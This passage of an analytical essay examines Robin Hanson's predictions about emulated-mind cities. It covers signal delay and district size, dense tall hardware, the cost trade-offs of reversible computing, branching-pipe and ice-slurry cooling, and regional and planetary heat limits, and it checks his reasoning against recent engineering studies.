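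Over longer distances, traders have built faster links instead of merging the markets. Firms with computers in New Jersey also need futures prices from Chicago, about 1,175 km away. Light takes at least 3.93 milliseconds to travel that far, according to *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (2013), and companies have built chains of microwave towers to approach that limit. A kilo-em in New Jersey would wait almost eight subjective seconds for a reply from Chicago.

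Traders still care about location in late 2026, as exchanges consider moving to the cloud. PTG's *Recommendations for Matching Engine Migration to Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), from a group of trading firms, asks exchanges to keep colocation available and to check whether a new site would start another race for speed between cities.

Most ems would also gain less from being close together than traders do. An arbitrageur, who profits from price differences between markets, loses a race by coming second, even by a nanosecond. Two ems in a meeting gain almost nothing from cutting a delay that neither notices. Trading is therefore evidence that firms will cluster when delay costs them money, but not that ordinary conversation would keep ems together in a city at a scale of 15 km.

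### One city or many districts?

The same delays might split a city up. Henson expects very fast minds to form separate cultures in spheres about 300 metres across, which he would sink in the ocean for cooling. Each sphere would hold around 28 million people running a million times as fast as humans. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued more mildly that if communication is slow relative to thought, communities would keep their own copies of the information they need. They would also work for long subjective periods between taking a contract and delivering the result.

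Hanson replied in *Henson On Ems* that most ems could not afford such speeds, and that how far apart people can easily converse has not determined the size of cities or cultures in the past. Cultures held together when messages took weeks, and many cultures survive today even though people can talk almost instantly across the world. He wrote that city size has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour.

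This is a good answer to the claim that cultures must break up, but it raises a problem for Hanson's own theory. Ems don't travel to meet, so meeting distance should play much of the role that commuting distance plays for people. If it doesn't, the 15 km figure is little help in estimating how large an em city would be.

The limit is also gradual. In a city 60 km across, a kilo-em could talk comfortably to everyone within 15 km, and each of those ems could talk to others further out. Because their ranges would overlap, the delay alone would not create borders between districts. Ems could also talk much more easily with adjacent districts than with distant ones, since the delay would be 0.2 subjective seconds across 30 km and 3.3 seconds across 500 km.

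Hanson's prediction of very local production weakens the case for one giant city. If each district makes most of its own goods and holds copies of the workers it needs, it has less reason to deal with its neighbours. Signal delay gives kilo-ems a good reason to form dense clusters a few tens of kilometres across, but whether those clusters would join into one giant city depends on how often ems in different clusters need to interact.

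## Why would the city be hot and tall, and could it be cooled?

An em city would be tall because space near its centre is expensive, and hot because its owners would pack that space with computers. Hanson thinks branching pipes could cool a city of almost any size. They probably could carry the heat out of the city, but it would be harder to get the heat out of the region and eventually off the planet.

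### Tall buildings and dense hardware

High central rents should change the computers as well as the buildings, according to *Infrastructure*. A machine that does twice as much work per cubic metre halves the rent on each unit of work, so an owner in the centre will buy it if the extra price is less than the rent it saves. On the outskirts, cheap, bulky machines make more sense. Hanson doubts that central computers would be fully deterministic (giving the same result every time) if that took more room and cooling. Brains are noisy, so an em could probably tolerate a few random errors.

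Each floor has to support the ones above it, so Hanson expects the highest floors to have computers that are lighter for the same speed, even if they cost more to run. Coolant is also heavy. A column of water a kilometre tall puts nearly 100 atmospheres of pressure on the pipes at its foot, so very tall buildings would need strong plumbing.

Hanson expects builders to assemble buildings quickly from modular units and to replace them sooner than we replace ours. Neighbouring buildings would connect into a lattice and brace one another against the wind. They would resist earthquakes less well than ours, perhaps because a big earthquake is unlikely to strike a building that stands for only a few months.

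### Half the budget for energy and cooling

Ordinary chips erase information at almost every step, and physics sets a minimum amount of heat for each bit erased. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, expected chips to reach that minimum around 2035. To save more energy after that, engineers would need reversible computing, which erases few bits and runs circuits slowly to limit heat. The energy such a circuit wastes per operation is proportional to its speed, so running it half as fast halves the waste per operation.

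An owner can therefore buy many slow processors or a few fast ones. Let *p* be the cost of owning and housing one processor for a given time, *s* its speed, and *q* a constant that reflects the price of energy and cooling. A processor does *s* operations per unit of time and wastes energy in proportion to *s* on each, so its energy and cooling cost *qs²*. *N* processors do *Ns* units of computing and cost *pN + qNs²*. Dividing the cost by the computing gives:

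cost per unit of computing = p/s + qs

Running faster spreads the cost of the hardware over more work but wastes more energy. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, at *p = qs²*, so half the budget goes on hardware and half on energy and cooling. The lowest cost is 2√(pq). (The post writes this result as C/s, cost divided by speed, but it should be C/V, cost divided by computing.)

Hanson concludes that future hardware gains will go partly into slower circuits and partly into more computing. For example, if processors became four times cheaper, the best speed would halve. The same budget would then buy four times as many processors, which would do twice as much computing for the same total heat. High rents in the centre would have the opposite effect if they raised the cost of housing a processor by more than the cost of cooling it. Owners there would then run their processors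 faster and hotter.

The even split depends on the energy wasted per operation being proportional to speed. If that waste rose with the square of speed, hardware would take two thirds of the budget. If each operation also wasted some energy at any speed, energy and cooling would take more than half. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a design tool for reversible circuits, supports Hanson's assumption that waste per operation is roughly proportional to speed. But when one of these circuits erases a bit, it loses the bit's whole charge, which wastes far more energy than the physical minimum. Avoiding erasure takes extra wiring and extra steps to undo earlier work. Ems would face the same problem when they talk, and Hanson expects them to coordinate so that they can later reverse their messages.

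So far, reversible chips exist only as prototypes. In August 2025 the London company Vaire Computing tested a chip called Ice River, which used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip for the same computation (Science News, *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*). Vaire's co-founder told eeNews Europe that the company deliberately kept the logic on its first chip simple (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*). The company plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, and FirstPrinciples reports theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes a superconducting design that recycles about 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next, but superconducting circuits work only in extreme cold, so they would not suit a hot city.

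Hanson's date of 2035 therefore looks possible for some commercial use, though a 30% saving is far less than his ems need. The engineers also face the trade-off in his formula. Their circuits are slow, so buyers would have to pay for more of them and pack them closely together.

### Could pipes carry the heat out?

A city twice as long, wide and tall contains eight times as many computers but has only four times the surface area, so each square metre of surface has to shed twice as much heat. On this reasoning, large cities should be much harder to cool than small ones.

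Hanson argues that fractal pipes, which branch repeatedly from large mains to tiny channels, could cool the city. One set would bring cool fluid to every part of the city and another would take the warm fluid away. Each time the city's volume doubled, it would need one more, larger size of main, and each new size would take up the same additional share of the volume. The pipes' share of the city would therefore grow only with the logarithm of its size, as would the pressure needed to drive the fluid. Output grows faster, as a power of city size, so Hanson concludes that larger cities could easily pay for their cooling.

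A simple layout (not Hanson's) shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose each main's width is a fixed fraction of the width of the block it serves, so that mains take up the same share of every block. A block twice as wide needs eight times as much coolant, through a main with four times the cross-section, so the coolant has to flow twice as fast. In smooth flow, the main's greater width offsets its greater length and the faster flow, so each doubling of block width adds the same pressure loss. But the flow in large mains is turbulent, and the loss would roughly quadruple with each doubling. Hanson says his rule also covers turbulent flow, but this layout does not support that.

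One of Hanson's readers objected that pipes would eventually fill the whole city even if their share of it grew only logarithmically. Hanson replied that engineers can also change other things, such as the pressure, and that the cost would still grow only with the logarithm. That works in principle, although higher pressure requires stronger pipes and more pumping. He doesn't say how much each doubling of the city's size would add to the pipes' share, which strongly affects how large the city could grow. If pipes filled half the city and each doubling added one percentage point, the city could double 50 times before it ran out of room, but if each added five points, it could double only ten times.

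The engineering probably comes from Adrian Bejan, who studies the shapes of flowing systems. Reis, in *Constructal Theory*, describes how Bejan looked for the best way to carry heat from an entire volume to a single point and found a branching tree, which he built up from small blocks to larger ones. In the best design for a block, the fluid loses as much pressure crossing the material as flowing along the central channel. The mathematics is the same as in Hanson's budget, because one loss falls as the other rises and their sum is lowest when they are equal. *The constructal law of organization in nature* lists traffic and the cooling of small electronics among the early applications, so a city would be a very large extrapolation.

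Animals also rely on branching pipes, and large animals use far less energy per kilogram than small ones. The physicist Geoffrey West, whom Hanson discusses in *City Travel Scaling*, attributes this to the limits of such pipes. If West is right, cities might face similar limits. Hanson replies that evolution never found the best designs. He explains in *Monster Pumps* that a heart pumps in pulses, which can bounce back from the places where vessels divide, and that outgoing and returning vessels often run close enough to leak heat into each other. A city could avoid the pulses by using continuous pumps. Heat leakage would be harder to avoid, because ice-cold and near-boiling pipes would have to run side by side all the way down to the smallest channels. Hanson later added that biologists have no good theory of why large animals are sluggish, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

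Hanson's estimate that pipes would fill about half the city is weaker than the logarithm argument. He starts from the half of the city's budget that would go on energy and cooling. He can imagine compact ways to supply energy, such as thorium reactors and superconducting cables, but no compact way to remove heat, so he expects pipes and the space they occupy to be the main expense.

But spending half the money on cooling need not mean that pipes fill half the city. If a cubic metre of pipe cost a tenth as much as a cubic metre of computers, including rent, equal spending on each would fill about 90% of the city with pipes. If most of the money went on electricity, the pipes could take up far less than half.

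### Ice in, near-boiling water out

Hanson suggests that the pipes might bring in a slurry of ice and water and carry out water close to boiling. A wide temperature range lets each litre carry more heat, so the pipes can be narrower. But the computers then have to be at least as hot as the water leaving them, because heat flows only from hotter things to cooler ones. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) describes a similar coolant that the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had proposed, with tiny capsules of ice in a runny liquid.

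Take a slurry that is a quarter ice. In each kilogram, melting the ice absorbs about 83 kilojoules (kJ) and heating the water from 0 to 100 °C absorbs another 419, for a total of about 500. A city that gives off a terawatt, or a trillion watts, would then need about 2,000 cubic metres of slurry a second, roughly what the Rhine carries past Cologne. The table compares this with other ways of using water. (The calculations are not Hanson's.)

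| Coolant | Heat absorbed per kilogram | Flow needed for one terawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Water warmed by 10 °C | 42 kJ | 24,000 m³ per second |
| Water warmed from 20 to 100 °C | 335 kJ | 3,000 m³ per second |
| Slurry, a quarter ice, warmed to 100 °C | 500 kJ | 2,000 m³ per second |
| Water at 20 °C, boiled into steam | 2,600 kJ | 380 m³ per second |

Most of the benefit comes from letting the water get very hot. Using ice slurry instead of water at 20 °C cuts the required flow by a third, but the ice has to be made first, so slurry makes sense only where space for pipes is very expensive. Boiling the water would absorb far more heat, but steam at ordinary pressure takes up more than 1,600 times as much room as water, so it would need enormous outlet pipes.

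Pipes could remove a terawatt of heat. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, report that a rack of computers in the next generation of AI data centres may use up to 130 kilowatts, nearly 19 times the 2021 level, and that projections of 500 to 600 kilowatts are increasingly common. A rack takes up about two cubic metres. A terawatt of 130-kilowatt racks, with as much space again for pipes, would fit in a cube about 310 metres wide. If the slurry entered through a tenth of one side, it would need to move at only 0.2 metres a second. A cube ten times as wide would give off 1,000 terawatts, and slurry entering through the same fraction of a side would need to move at about 2 metres a second. Turbulence would not be a serious obstacle at these speeds.

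Data centres are also moving towards hotter water, but they are doing so because water warmer than the outside air can shed its heat without a chiller. They therefore want the water to be warm when it enters, whereas Hanson's scheme starts with ice. Zhang and colleagues simulated liquid cooling in 57 cities across 19 climate zones. They found that in every zone, systems that evaporate water could run without chillers at least 99.5% of the time if the water entered the racks at 33 °C, and dry systems could do the same at 49 °C. Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips already accept water at up to 45 °C.

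Chips use more power when the water cooling them is hotter, and Zhang and colleagues found that the temperature with the most efficient cooling does not always give the lowest total energy use. This increase in power use would be larger in a near-boiling city. Even the theoretical minimum heat for erasing a bit is 27% higher at 100 °C than at 20 °C. In an earlier post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposed air cooling on the outskirts, water closer in and perhaps molten salt near the centre. The salts that engineers use to carry heat mostly melt well above 100 °C, so computers there would have to run even hotter.

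### Where would the heat go?

Hanson claims that cooling would not limit city size as long as there are large reservoirs of cool air or water nearby. The size of the reservoirs needed depends on how much energy ems use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a trillion kilo-ems, each running at a thousand times human speed, would give off 20,000 terawatts on hardware no more efficient than a brain. That is about a sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Hanson expects reversible hardware to use much less energy than a brain at the same speed. It would have to be 20,000 times as efficient as a brain to keep a trillion kilo-ems within one terawatt.

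Even one terawatt of heat is roughly a hundred times the capacity of all Manhattan's cooling systems, which *Using AI to Measure Cooling Demand from Aerial Imagery* (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 2025) puts at about 10.6 gigawatts. Spread over a circle 15 km in radius, a terawatt comes to about 1,400 watts per square metre, which is stronger than midday sunshine and would continue all night. If the city cooled itself by evaporating water at the rates Zhang and colleagues calculate for data centres, it would lose 100 to 730 cubic metres of water a second.

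The sea is a better place to put the heat. Data centres that use seawater typically return it 3–5 °C warmer, and *Computing at Sea* (2026) describes the effect as negligible in open water at today's scale. In enclosed bays, where water circulates less, the heat could harm coral reefs and fish spawning grounds. A city using a terawatt would release 10,000 times as much heat as a 100-megawatt data centre. To return its water only 3–5 °C warmer, it would need 50,000 to 80,000 cubic metres of seawater a second, a quarter to two fifths of the Amazon's flow. A coastal city might manage this with long pipes into deep water, but a city far inland could not.

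Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, used satellite records from 2004 to 2024 to measure warming around existing AI data centres. After the centres opened, the land surface at their sites became about 2 °C warmer on average, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The average rise was still 1 °C as far as 4.5 km away. These are temperatures of the ground and roofs, not the air, and waste heat is unlikely to explain most of the rise. Spread over a circle of 4.5 km radius, the heat from a 100-megawatt data centre would add about 1.6 watts per square metre, less than 1% of average sunlight. Replacing fields with roofs and car parks also warms the surface. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much an em city's waste heat would warm its surroundings.

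The last limit is how much heat the Earth can radiate into space. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and has to radiate the same amount back. An extra 1,200 terawatts would warm it by more than half a degree Celsius, before any feedbacks. If heat grew as fast as Hanson's economy, doubling every month, it would rise from one terawatt to about that level in ten months. It could not keep growing that fast through a two-year em era, because after 24 doublings it would be about 140 times the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

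More efficient hardware would delay this. But in Hanson's formula, processors have to become four times cheaper to halve the heat per computation, so hardware would have to improve extremely fast to offset an economy that doubles every month. Either growth would slow well before the end of the era, or the ems would have to start with far less than a terawatt.

### Who would get the space and the cooling?

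In a crowded city, one tenant's heat, vibration and weight affect its neighbours. Today a single owner usually plans a large computing centre and uses mostly uniform parts, but Hanson thinks a city with many different organisations would be too complicated to plan that way. He proposes combinatorial auctions, in which people bid for whole packages instead of separate items, because cooling is worth little without space and power.

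A bidder could state the volume and shape of the space it wanted, the power and cooling it needed, and the highest price it would pay for them. It could also specify the signal distance to particular neighbours, the routes for swapping parts in and out, and how much vibration it would accept or cause. A tenant with a strong enough structure could sell support to neighbouring towers. Utility companies would bid to supply each place. Bidders would state how long they would commit and what penalty they would pay for breaking the agreement. The revenue would cover the fixed costs of the utilities and repay the city's investors.

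The auction would let tenants who run hot pay for extra cooling, and would give tenants who could easily move a reason to do so. But computer scientists know of no method that quickly finds the best combination of bids in every large case, so the organisers would probably have to settle for a good one. They would also need to hurry, since an auction that took a day would feel like years to a kilo-em. Hanson lists cities that are not dense enough among the likely failures of markets.
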